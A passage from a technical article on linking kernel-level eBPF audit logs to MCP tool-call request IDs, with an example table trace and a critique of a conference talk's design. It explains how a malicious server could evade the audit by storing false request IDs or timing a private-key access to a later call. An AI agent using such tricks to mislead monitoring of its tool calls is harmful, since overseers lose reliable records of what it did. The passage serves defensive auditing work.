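For a stdio server, the explanation would need a way to reach the model. A wrapper could add the kernel's reason to the error result it relays.

### Tying system calls to a request

If an investigator finds that the file server opened `/etc/passwd`, the next step is to find out which tool call caused it. The kernel's log has a process ID, whereas the MCP message has a request ID. At the MCP Dev Summit in Bengaluru in June 2026, Anand, in *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, proposed a simple way to connect them. When a call arrives, the server stores its request ID in a table in the kernel, under the server's own process ID. An eBPF program copies the entry whenever a process in the table starts a child:

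```text
call 42 arrives               table[12345] = 42
12345 starts process 12400    table[12400] = 42
12400 opens /etc/passwd       log: request 42, process 12400, /etc/passwd
```

The child process doesn't have to cooperate, so this works even if the tool runs a shell command that starts further programs. LSM hooks can use the same table to refuse a connection and log the request that led to it. Anand's slides list the requirements as Linux 5.7 or later, a kernel built with support for eBPF security hooks, and the `CAP_BPF` privilege. They report an overhead below 1% of processor time.

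The server itself makes the first entry in the table, so Anand's claim that eBPF is the only tamper-resistant audit layer for MCP tools is too strong for this design. A malicious server could store the wrong request ID or none, and most existing servers have no code to write to the table. It would be safer for a wrapper or local gateway to make the entry through a privileged helper just before forwarding the call. Since request IDs are unique only within one client's connection, the entry should also identify the connection.

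Simultaneous calls are a harder problem. The table has one entry per process, so if the file server receives call 43 while it is still working on call 42, the new entry replaces the old one and the log attributes the rest of the work on call 42 to call 43. A wrapper could avoid this by sending one call at a time, but quick calls would then have to wait behind slow ones. Even then, a malicious server could wait for the next call before opening the private key, and the log would link the key to an unrelated request.
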